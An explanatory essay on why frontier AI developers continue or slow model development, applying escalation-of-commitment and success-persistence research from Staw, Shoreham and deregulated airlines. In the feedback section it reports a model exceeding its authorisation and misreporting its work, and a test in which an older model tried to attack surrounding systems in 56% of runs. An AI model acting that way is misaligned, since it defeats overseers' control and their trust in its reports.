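# Escalation in the AI race: how success affects developers' decisions to continue or slow down

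## The decision to continue, and when continuing is a mistake

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI are frontier developers, and they compete for customers, capital and researchers. Each repeatedly has to choose between moving on to a more capable model and waiting. Here, a decision to continue means a choice to start, resume or release a more capable model when the developer could realistically have delayed or stopped.

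In September 2026, several of the people who make these choices argued for going slower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry should slow down whenever safeguards cannot keep pace, and Business Standard reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. This is usually called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* applies the word to a whole country or to the world, which is harder than slowing one company. If one company slows down and its rivals carry on, the frontier can keep moving as fast as before.

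Psychologists and organisational researchers have described several ways in which people continue when they should not. They put more money into failing projects, stick to strategies that used to work, overrate their own skill, and treat a lucky escape as proof of safety. To judge whether any of this explains what AI companies do, we first need a way to tell mistaken decisions from reasonable ones, and from ones that benefited the company but harmed everyone else.

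### How a model comes about, and where a developer can slow down

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of data, from which it learns general knowledge and skills. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers test the model along the way, and their own employees start using it before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these stages into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

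Internal use is easy to overlook as a form of deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify calling a system safe enough, defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By that definition, a model that employees use for practical work is already deployed, even if the public has never heard of it. It may also have more access than a customer would give it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI employees can give an internal model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure.

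A developer can slow down at any of these points:

- **Before pretraining**, it can put off the start. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, in an announcement quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Smaller research runs went on, as UA.News noted.
- **During reinforcement learning**, it can pause everything or only some runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause for models meant for deployment, a longer hold on the largest planned run, and separate decisions on when each smaller workload could resume.
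- **Between training and internal use**, it can wait. Anthropic introduced a 14-day period before it uses a new model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Safety research is exempt.
- **At release**, it can withhold the model, cancel it, or sell it with the riskiest abilities closed to most users. The last of these is what OpenAI planned for its model Astra in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

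From outside, a delayed release and a cancelled one are hard to tell apart. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported a delay, while *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'* (Bell) reported that the company had scrapped the planned release. Stricter rules also slow a company down without an announced pause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

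Stopping is also harder to justify financially late in a model's development than early, even for a fully rational company. A developer that stops before pretraining saves nearly the whole cost of the model. Just before release, it has already spent most of that money and can't recover it, so stopping would save only the small remaining cost and give up all the expected revenue.

### Who decides

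Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards and when the company would stop. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that the ones it examined set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards fall short. On paper, a company therefore makes part of the decision to continue in advance.

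OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets rules for when a model needs safeguards, but people still have to apply them. A model that reaches "High" capability stays unreleased until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

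The other companies divide the work differently. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies, lists internal councils at Google DeepMind that review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. At Anthropic, high-risk cases go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to keep it focused on its mission. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run the company through a special share and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust.

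Executives can also change the rules. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Lower-level staff who are on call also make some decisions to stop. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

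Investors have no formal role in any of these procedures, but they supply the money and set the share price. Anthropic's wait is 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors who want new models quickly. That is plausible, but UNN's only evidence is the difference between the two periods, and Amodei has said that Anthropic may extend its wait.

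### Three kinds of feedback

Performance feedback is what an organisation learns from its own results. A frontier developer gets three kinds. Capability results are a model's test scores, the exploits it finds and the theorems it proves. Commercial results are revenue, customers and the company's valuation. Safety results include tests of whether a model stays within its instructions, failures of the barriers around it, and accidents.

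A model can become more useful while falling short on safety, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users, according to Bell. Beaumont also described the model as more persistent at finishing tasks, a gain that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence, but it is a reason to worry when an agent is denied access to something.

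A capability success can also be a reason to slow down. The first Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI cited this result among the evidence on Astra's cyber abilities, which it judged to be at the Critical level, and that judgment meant stronger safeguards and a later release. Safety results can also support a decision to continue. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own tests, run under its own conditions, but a developer that believed the results had a reason to proceed.

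Commercial results are the hardest kind of success to interpret as evidence about safety. Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and later settled around $1.3 trillion, Scripps News reported. These figures reflect what investors expect to earn, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* pointed out that the value depends on the spread of a technology that its own makers think could cause worldwide harm. Restraint also does not always lower a company's share price. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning that its pretraining delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary. However, index funds had to buy the stock that same day, and nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the news.

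### When is it a mistake to continue?

Continuing is an error of judgement only if it was a poor choice given the developer's own aims and the evidence available at the time. The outcome alone does not show whether it was an error, because a sound decision can end in disaster and a reckless one can turn out well.

The condition about evidence matters because someone whose aims stayed the same could have had sound reasons to continue in 2023 and to slow down in 2026. According to Business Standard, Amodei has said that slowing down made little sense to him in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or mount serious cyberattacks, but that the situation is now "totally different".

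A model's success is also evidence about how well the next one will do. Suppose a new model costs 5 to build and will bring in either 10 or 2, with even odds. The expected return is 6, for an expected profit of 1. If strong sales of the current model raise the chance of the better outcome to 80%, the expected return rises to 8.4 and the expected profit to 3.4. A careful investor would spend more after that success, so a company's decision to continue after good news does not by itself show bias.

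Good news about returns, however, is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that each release carries a 2% chance of catastrophe or a 0.2% chance. After five releases without a catastrophe, it should still give the 2% estimate a probability of about 48%, because a clean record had a 90% chance of occurring if the risk was 2% and a 99% chance if it was 0.2%. If its executives conclude from this record that the danger is small, they are more confident than the evidence justifies.

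Continuing can harm the public even when the company has the same facts as everyone else and makes no mistake. Suppose continuing gains a company 10 and carries a 2% chance of a loss of 1,000. The company would bear only 100 of that loss, because it cannot lose more than it owns, and other people would bear the rest. The company's expected gain is 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 8, while the expected gain for society as a whole is 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10. The company will continue if it puts the chance of disaster below 10%, but society would want it to stop at anything above 1%. If the chance is between 1% and 10%, the company will therefore continue when society would want it to stop.

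Varying the figures separates the possible explanations of a decision to continue:

| Chance of disaster on the evidence | Chance the company believes in | Company's expected result on the evidence | Society's expected result on the evidence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | +9.5 | +5 | Sound choice |
| 2% | 2% | +8 | −10 | Incentive that the public does not share |
| 2% | 0.2% | +8 | −10 | The same incentive, plus a bias that changes nothing |
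| 12% | 2% | −2 | −110 | Error of judgement |

In the third row, the company underestimates the risk by a factor of ten, but it would make the same decision if it estimated the risk correctly. Evidence that executives underrate a risk is therefore not enough to show that this error drove their decision.

Two assumptions in the example are open to dispute. It counts only the company's gain as a benefit, but a model that speeds up medical research might be worth much more to the world than to its maker. If the total gain were 30, society's expected gain would be +10 and the conflict would disappear. The example also assumes the danger goes away when the company stops. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argued that if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and about 60% when someone else does, stopping alone is a mistake. That conclusion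 follows from the numbers, but they are guesses, and a company has a strong incentive to guess that it is more careful than its rivals.

Whether continuing is a mistake also depends on the developer's aims. A firm that cares only about profit can ignore the other 900 of the loss. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. Under aims like these, the whole 1,000 counts, and the decision in the second row is a failure by the company's own standards. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and readers can check that claim against what the company did. The same decision may be judged differently depending on whether the judgment uses a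 company's stated aims or the aims its conduct suggests.

### What to ask of a real decision

Nobody outside a company sees its probabilities, so for an actual decision one has to work back from what is visible. Six questions help:

1. **What were the developer's own results?** This covers all three kinds of feedback in the period before the choice, including any conflict among them.
2. **What warning signs did the deciders have at the time?** A flaw that investigators found months later does not count against them, unless they had avoided looking.
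3. **Where did the company stand against its rivals?** The passage that StanislavKrym quotes puts the leading American developers rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a large part of such a lead, and a small part of a lead of two years.
4. **What exactly did it choose, and what did that cost?** Delaying a training run while current products go on selling is a different sacrifice from withholding a finished model.
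5. **What reason did it give?** A reason in a document that carries legal penalties for falsehood deserves more weight than one in an essay or a post.
6. **Which other explanations fit the same facts?**

Anthropic's delay shows how much can depend on the last of these. Amodei presented it as a voluntary step towards a higher standard of safety. Archimedes, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches objected that no outsider had seen the original November date or could confirm the new one, but accepted that some delay had occurred because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus. The prospectus does not establish why the company moved the date.

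## Escalation of commitment: carrying on after bad news

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a course of action after bad news about it than its prospects justify. Suppose a company has spent 80 on a product, needs another 20 to finish it, and expects it to bring in 30. The project will lose 70 overall, but finishing it still leaves the company 10 better off than stopping, so finishing is a rational reinvestment. If bad news then cuts the expected revenue to 15, finishing adds a further loss of 5, and a company that goes ahead anyway is escalating. Neither calculation includes the 80, because the company can't get it back.

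Perseverance can look like escalation of commitment from the outside. A founder who keeps going through years of losses may have good reason to expect success, and people who call her persevering usually mean that she had good reason to. But observers tend to choose between the two terms once they know how the project turned out.

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to give weight to money, time or effort already spent. It can cause escalation, but it can also occur without bad news. For example, a person might hold non-refundable tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and expect to enjoy the $50 trip more. If she goes on the $100 trip to avoid wasting the larger sum, she shows the effect, even though nothing has gone wrong with either trip. People can also escalate when they have spent very little, for instance to avoid admitting that they chose badly.

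### Staw's experiment

The classic test comes from Barry Staw, an organisational researcher then at Northwestern University. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play an executive at a fictional company with falling earnings. It went as follows:

1. Participants read about the company's two divisions, consumer products and industrial products, with ten years of sales and profit figures for each.
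2. Some of them chose which division would get an extra $10 million for research and development. The rest learned that another executive had already chosen.
3. Everyone then saw results for the next five years. In one version the chosen division had returned to profit while the other sank further, and in the other version the reverse had happened.
4. Participants divided a further $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

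*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that participants who had made the first choice and seen it fail put 64.8% of the new money, about $13 million, back into the same division. Those whose choice had gone well put in 46.0%, or about $9.2 million. People who had made the losing choice themselves gave that division significantly more than people who had inherited the choice, but the two groups did not differ reliably when the choice had gone well.

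Responsible participants whose division was successful gave 54% of the money to the other division, which was doing badly. The struggling division therefore got the larger share whether or not the participant had picked it. Some participants may have thought that a weak division needed the money more. So the better evidence for escalation is the difference in how much the failing division got from people who had chosen it and people who had not, since both groups saw the same figures.

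Many early follow-up studies also found escalation, but several attempts to repeat Staw's result have failed. Armstrong and colleagues changed the case from research to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 participants, all of whom had made the first choice themselves. Participants reinvested an average of 54.1% after bad results and about 55% after good ones. An earlier replication by Singer and Singer, described in the same paper, kept the research setting and found that 96 participants who had made the first choice put only 46% back into a failing project.

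Neither of these studies compared people responsible for the original decision with people who had inherited it. Michał Białek and two co-authors made that comparison in the Economics and Business Review (2021), with 365 Polish speakers and a translation of Staw's materials. They found no effect of responsibility, and their participants gave more to successful projects than to failing ones. The researchers call that preference consistent with Staw's result, but Staw's responsible participants gave more to failing projects. The replication also left out a step in which Staw's participants explained their first choice in writing. Doing so may make people more attached to their choice, so the omission could have weakened the effect.

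FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this failure alongside one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, reports partial support for Staw. Escalation probably happens under some conditions, but we can't assume that an executive will spend more merely because a project is failing.

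### Why people might put in more

Staw's own explanation was self-justification. People who have made a bad choice want to show themselves and others that they are competent, and success at the second attempt would make the first decision look right. This explains why responsibility should matter, and why good news should not have the same effect, since people don't need to defend a successful choice.

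Another explanation comes from prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who is already behind will therefore gamble to get back to even. Suppose a manager has lost 50 and can spend 10 more for a 15% chance of earning 60. If she stops, she has lost 50 for certain. If she continues, she has a 15% chance of breaking even and an 85% chance of losing 60 in total, so her expected loss is 51, slightly worse than stopping. But if the pain of a loss grows with its square root, the certain loss hurts by 7.07 and the gamble by only 0.85 × 7.75 = 6.58 on average, so she gambles.

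A new manager who ignores the lost 50 would choose between keeping what she has and taking a gamble with a 15% chance of gaining 50 and an 85% chance of losing 10. On the same square-root scale, the gamble is worth 1.06 − 2.69 = −1.63, so she turns it down. De Bondt and Makhija (1988) argued that prospect theory can reconcile the sunk-cost effect with older ideas about how firms invest.

How close a project is to completion may matter more than how much money has been spent on it. Garland and Conlon (1998) studied experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced business students, and found that the degree of completion strongly affected their willingness to invest, with no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. They suggest that as a project advances, finishing it gradually displaces people's original goals. In most real projects, spending and completion rise together, so people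 who seem to continue because of past spending may actually be continuing because they want to finish.

That finding conflicts with *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, which combined 20 experiments and found a large sunk-cost effect, stronger for information technology projects than for others. Both findings could be right if some of the pooled experiments let participants infer progress from spending. Even a large effect in such experiments mainly shows how people respond to a written scenario, without the colleagues, auditors and career concerns that a real executive has to consider.

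By 2012, researchers had proposed many more causes of escalation than they had compared. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) used meta-analysis to compare the proposed causes and how much the rival theories could explain. Sleesman later emphasised causes beyond the individual decision, telling Delaware Public Media that people carry on partly because of ego, because their identity becomes tied to a project, and because a culture of never giving up encourages them to.

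### Shoreham and the four groups of causes

Staw and his co-author Jerry Ross sorted the causes into four groups: project, psychological, social and organisational. They then applied this scheme to the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York. When the Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966, it expected to pay $75 million. Ross and Staw (1993) report in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* that the cost rose to more than $5 billion over the next 23 years, and that the company gave the plant up without ever operating it. US consumer prices nearly quadrupled in that time, so the cost rose roughly seventeenfold in real terms.

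Project causes are the economic features of the project itself. A nuclear plant takes years to build and earns nothing until it runs, so managers can learn little from early losses about whether it will be profitable. The company built Shoreham between 1973 and 1984, and the unfinished reactor would have been worth very little to anyone else. At each stage, managers could compare the remaining cost with the value of a working plant, and that comparison can favour finishing even when the original plan was a mistake.

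The psychological causes are those found in laboratory studies, such as self-justification and the urge to recover a loss. The social causes come from how other people will view the decision. Opposition to Shoreham grew after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, with large protests and about two dozen local groups opposing Shoreham. In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that it could not safely evacuate the area in an emergency. A company that withdraws under such pressure also concedes that its critics were right, which gives its managers a reason to continue that is unrelated to supplying electricity.

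Organisational causes develop as a project grows. Departments, contractors and careers come to depend on it, and eventually the company's finances do too. Once a utility has billions of dollars in one plant, cancelling the plant may threaten the utility itself. Staw and Ross proposed that project economics dominate at the start, psychological and social pressures once results turn bad, and organisational causes later. They found support for this sequence at Shoreham.

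The company finally withdrew from the project through an agreement it negotiated with New York State. Its managers did not have to conclude on their own that the plant was a mistake, and an outside party helped settle the terms.

Shoreham is a single case, and Ross and Staw picked it because it ended badly. De Bondt and Makhija studied the wider industry, examining how share prices moved when American utilities completed or cancelled nuclear plants before March 1984. If managers were persisting with plants that destroyed value, share prices should have risen on news of a cancellation, but the results were mixed.

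### The Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat

A project can also lose its original purpose while it is going well. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left in late 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up its attempt. Most of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

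Participants later gave several reasons for carrying on. Some said the bomb might shorten the continuing war with Japan. Rotblat recalled that scientific curiosity was the most common motive among those he asked, and that some worried about their careers. The physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting on what the bomb would mean for the world. There, Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued for finishing it so that the public would know about it before nations designed the post-war order. Richard Feynman did not reconsider his original reason for joining once Germany was out of the war, and he later reproached himself for this.

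This was not escalation in Staw's sense, since the scientists had no failure to make up for. Feynman's account does fit the goal displacement that Garland and Conlon describe, because he joined to beat Germany and later was simply working to finish the bomb. The argument about Japan, however, was a new reason for the same work, and a person can reconsider carefully and still stay for such a reason. These explanations come from memory, and the people who gave them knew about Hiroshima, so they are weak evidence of what anyone was thinking in May 1945.

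### The case that continuing is rational

Critics of escalation research argue that much of what it describes is sensible. Their point is strong for Staw's experiment, because the case did not tell participants what the next dollar would earn in each division, which they needed to know to decide well. Armstrong and colleagues point out that participants could rationally justify investing in either. In one of their experiments, 31% of participants said afterwards that they had too little information, and in another, 61% wanted more. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues went further in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon* and built a simulation that produces apparent escalation even though the simulated managers make no errors.

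Outside the laboratory, people can have at least three good reasons to continue after bad news. The first is that finishing may cost less than it would earn, as with the product that needed 20 more to earn 30.

Option value can also justify continuing after bad news. Suppose a company can spend 2 on six more months of work that will reveal whether a project can succeed. The chance of success is 20%, and a successful project would then cost 10 to finish and bring in 30. Committing now to finish the project regardless of what the work reveals has an expected value of 0.2 × 30 − 12 = −6. Paying for the six months and finishing only if the news is good has an expected value of 0.2 × 20 − 2 = +2. The company would be buying information worth more than it costs, though an outsider who sees it spend the 2 after a run of bad results might call it escalation.

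Reputation can also be a reason to continue. If a supplier abandons a difficult product, customers may no longer trust it to support the next one. But sometimes the manager is protecting her own reputation. If her career depends on having no failures on her record, she may have sound personal reasons to keep a bad project alive even though it costs the shareholders money. Correcting her beliefs about the project would not solve this, because the problem is her incentives.

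The main reply to the critics is that remaining cost and option value do not depend on who made the first decision. If two people see the same figures and only the one who chose the project wants to continue, these factors cannot explain the difference. Reputation could, but participants in a role-play have little reputation to lose. The reply is good in principle, but Białek's team failed to find a difference between people who chose the project and people who did not.

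Option value also requires that the company be willing to stop if the news is bad, which observers can check. If it said beforehand which result would end the project, got that result and carried on anyway, it did not use the information. The information must also arrive before the harm. Another six months of work on an unprofitable product risks only money, but on a dangerous system it may cause the accident that the company hoped to learn about. In that case a pause also has option value, because a developer can resume training later but cannot undo a disaster.

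### How well this fits an AI developer

A frontier developer can have rising revenue and alarming safety results in the same month. The revenue may be a reason to build another model, while the safety results are a reason not to. Staw's participants never faced this conflict because their only goal was profit and their bad news was about profit.

In the previous section's example, the company would bear only a tenth of the loss from a disaster. Suppose an accident raises the chance of disaster from 0.5% to 2%. Continuing is still profitable for the company, but society would now want it to stop. A company that counts only its own money will continue, and this isn't escalation because its prospects are still excellent. Continuing would be escalation if the company counted the whole loss, as the stated missions of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest they should. More spending after bad safety news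 is therefore not enough to show that a developer is escalating, because that depends on whose losses it is trying to avoid.

Self-justification could still influence AI developers. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all helped found the organisations they lead or the laboratories that became part of them, like Staw's responsible participants, who had made the original decision themselves. An accident threatens their claim that they can build this technology safely, and they can cite strong sales in reply. Ambiguous evidence may make self-justification easier. In experiments on failing investments, people invested more when the feedback was ambiguous and less when they could buy further information. If self-justification matters at AI companies, executives who inherited a programme should react more strongly to its safety failures than the people who started it, but there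 have been too few changes of leadership to test this.

Loss framing is a poor explanation for escalation by a developer that is winning. A company with record revenue is ahead of almost any reference point based on its own past, so prospect theory predicts caution. It would predict gambling only if executives measured themselves against something higher, such as a rival's results or a valuation they had promised to investors. That might be true of a developer that has fallen behind.

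Nearness to completion applies best to AI development, because it doesn't depend on an earlier failure. By the time a model is ready for release, hundreds of people may have worked towards the release date. Yet OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra at that point. This case shows that a developer can resist the pressure to release, but one case can't show how strong that pressure is in general.

The organisational causes also apply to AI companies, but whereas careers and finances at Shoreham became tied to a project that was getting worse, at a successful AI company they become tied to one that earns more each year. Managers who keep a strategy because it works are not escalating, though successful firms have their own form of persistence. Rivalry adds another pressure, as in the dollar auction, a game in which the losing bidder also has to pay.

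### Sunk costs and contracts that still bind

AI companies commit very large sums to chips and data centres, and commentators often say that they have spent too much to stop. That claim mixes up payments that affect the decision differently. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, include among the quantities that may be crucial to a decision the costs that arise only if a project stops. Applied to a planned training run, the distinction looks like this:

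| Type of cost | Example | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Already paid, not recoverable | Last year's training runs | None |
| Due whether or not the run goes ahead | A fixed lease on a data centre | None, though the other uses of the data centre matter |
| Due only if the company stops | A penalty for cancelling an order | A reason to continue, up to the size of the penalty |
| Due only if the company continues | Electricity and staff time for the run | A reason to stop |

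Only the first row is a sunk cost in the strict sense. An executive who cites last year's spending as a reason to go on is making the sunk-cost error. Citing a cancellation penalty may be correct, but only if the penalty is larger than the loss from continuing. If continuing would lose 50 and cancelling would cost 10, the company should cancel.

The second row is probably the most important for AI. A developer that owes 30 for computing capacity next year must pay it whether or not it trains a new model. But if it delays the run, it can use the machines to serve existing customers or run safety research, or it can rent them out. If those uses are worth 20, the new model has to earn more than 20 from that capacity to be the better choice, and the 30 does not affect the decision. Anthropic continued its smaller research runs when it postponed its pretraining run, so a delay need not leave the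 machines idle.

A lease can still put pressure on a company that needs revenue from its next model to pay for it. If stopping would lead to bankruptcy, the cost of bankruptcy belongs in the third row, and executives who take it into account are not committing the sunk-cost fallacy. Executives who signed the lease before any warning signs may have been unlucky, but signing after a serious accident is itself a decision to continue, so they cannot fairly cite the lease later as the reason they had no choice.

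## Persistence after success

Persistence after success means keeping a strategy because it has worked, even when conditions have changed. Staw's participants stuck with a losing choice in the hope that things would improve, whereas a company that persists after success expects its strategy to keep working. The leading AI developers have had far more success than failure, so this explanation fits them better than escalation of commitment does.

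Persisting with a strategy that has worked is usually sensible, because a company that dropped every successful strategy would never become good at anything. It becomes a mistake when conditions change and managers carry on as before, even though they could have known about the change.

### Aspiration levels

Richard Cyert and James March set out the theory of performance feedback in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They argued that managers compare results with an aspiration level, the result below which they regard the organisation as failing, and search for something new mainly when results fall short, rather than constantly looking for the best possible strategy. In *Organizational Learning* (1988), Levitt and March added that organisations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. A company that narrowly misses its target may therefore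 change much more than one that narrowly beats it.

The theory had little evidence behind it for 30 years. *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (Greve, 2020) recounts how Henrich Greve, an organisational researcher, realised in 1993 that he could test it with data on American radio stations' market shares and format changes, which he had collected for an unrelated dissertation. A 5% share may be a success for one station and a failure for another, so each station's share has to be judged against its aspiration. Greve found that stations became less likely to change format as their performance rose.

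Aspirations also move. Researchers commonly assume that they follow an organisation's own past results, and often write this as:

A(t) = a A(t−1) + (1 − a) P(t−1)

Here A(t) is the aspiration in period t, P(t−1) is the result in the period before, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the old aspiration. Suppose a is 0.5, the aspiration starts at 10, and the company's results are 20, 40, 40 and 40:

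| Period | Aspiration | Result | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| 2 | 15 | 40 | +25 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 40 | +12.5 |
| 4 | 33.75 | 40 | +6.25 |

In period 4 the company is still earning four times its original aspiration, but its managers now see that as almost ordinary. By period 5 the aspiration is about 36.9, so they would count a result of 36 as a failure, even though it is 80% higher than the result that pleased them in period 1.

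If a is 0.9 instead, aspirations adapt slowly and the surplus in period 4 is still about 23.5. Levitt and March pointed out a drawback at each extreme. Targets that adapt very fast stay close to current results, so whether a company beats them is almost a matter of chance. When targets adapt very slowly, a company can keep succeeding or failing for years, whatever it does.

When a company's results keep growing, its aspiration lags behind them because it is based on earlier, smaller results. With a at 0.5, a company whose results double every period ends up with results about three times its aspiration. If it has reached 120 against an aspiration of 40, its next aspiration is 80, so its results could fall by a third before its managers thought anything was wrong.

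Managers also compare their company with its competitors. In period 4, the company in the table is 6.25 above its own history, but if its rivals average 60, it is 20 below them. The same result can lead managers to keep the strategy or change it, depending on which comparison they take more seriously.

### Airlines and trucking companies after deregulation

To find out whether success makes companies slower to adapt, researchers need an event that suddenly makes old strategies worse. *The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) used the deregulation of the American airline and trucking industries. Until 1978 a federal board controlled which airlines could enter the market and what they could charge, so airlines competed mainly by adding flights and improving service. After deregulation, some airlines routed passengers through hub airports, and others offered cheap flights with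 few comforts. Trucking went through a similar change in 1980.

The researchers studied 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies for five years before deregulation and five years after. They measured past success by how far a company's return on sales had exceeded the industry median. To measure persistence, they used seven ratios that reflect strategy, such as an airline's marketing expenses per mile or a trucking company's average length of haul. The less these ratios varied in the five years after deregulation, the more persistent they considered the company.

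More successful companies persisted more in both industries. A rise of one standard deviation in past performance was associated with a rise in persistence of 0.83 standard deviations among airlines and 0.24 among trucking companies. These estimates control for the company's size, the diversity of its markets and a change of chief executive.

Companies that persisted also saw their performance decline more. The corresponding figures were −0.82 for airlines and −0.13 for trucking, though the trucking result was only borderline significant. Some of that decline might have happened anyway. Unusually good results are partly luck, so the best performers tend to fall back towards the average, and the best performers were also the ones that persisted. The estimates did not adjust for how well each company had done before deregulation. But the study may also understate the harm from persisting, because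 the airline sample included only carriers that held certificates throughout the ten years and so left out any that persisted until they went out of business.

Audia and colleagues cite earlier work on hospitals, semiconductor producers and several other industries in which successful organisations changed less. They also cite three studies, of railroads, savings and loan associations, and liberal arts colleges, in which organisations that kept their old strategies after a major change did worse.

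### The laboratory study

Company records do not show what managers were thinking, so Audia and colleagues also ran an experiment. They had 168 final-year students each run a mobile phone company in a computer simulation. Each company started with 7% of its regional market, and the goal was to reach 25%.

For the first eight rounds, each representing a year, the market grew quickly and companies did best by expanding their sales force and advertising. The government then removed the barriers between regions and growth slowed. After that, cutting prices and forming alliances worked better. To vary how successful participants were, the researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, more detailed advice at the start.

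More successful participants persisted more with the old strategy after the change, with a coefficient of 0.40. Because the old strategy in this game was to grow, persisting meant continuing to increase spending on sales staff and advertising at roughly the earlier rate.

Most participants noticed that the regulator had changed the industry. Participants' average agreement with a statement to that effect was 5.31 on a scale from 1 to 7. But those who had noticed the change were no less likely to persist. They had also received several warnings before the change.

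The researchers had measured possible reasons for this. Successful participants were more satisfied, had more confidence in their current strategy and their own ability, and set higher goals. They asked for about as much information as the others, but less of it came from executives who had questioned their judgement. When the researchers accounted for these differences, the coefficient for success fell from 0.40 to 0.12 and was no longer significant.

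Satisfied participants set higher goals and tried to reach them with the strategy they already knew, rather than becoming idle as the usual idea of complacency would suggest. The evidence about critics is less clear. Requests to critics correlated only weakly with persistence (−0.11). The link was strong once the analysis held requests to supporters constant, but participants who consulted one group usually consulted the other, so the two effects are hard to separate. Audia and colleagues report that further analyses supported a role for critics.

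The experiment has other weaknesses. Some participants succeeded because of advice that recommended the old strategy, so they may have kept to that strategy partly because they trusted the advice. They probably also had more money to spend, and the measure of persistence depended on spending. It is unsurprising that persistence reduced profits, since the researchers programmed the simulation so that the old strategy would stop working. Audia and colleagues warn that executives may behave differently from students and that the findings may not apply to high-technology industries, where conditions change continuously.

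### The competency trap

A company can also keep using an inferior method because it has become very good at it. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. Good results with the method lead an organisation to keep practising it, so it never gets enough experience with a better method to make that one worth using.

Research on aircraft production in the 1930s and 1940s found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as more were built, roughly following C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), where C(n) is the cost of the nth airframe. If b is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts that cost by about 20%. A company that has built thousands of units one way is therefore comparing a well-practised method with one it has barely tried when it considers an alternative.

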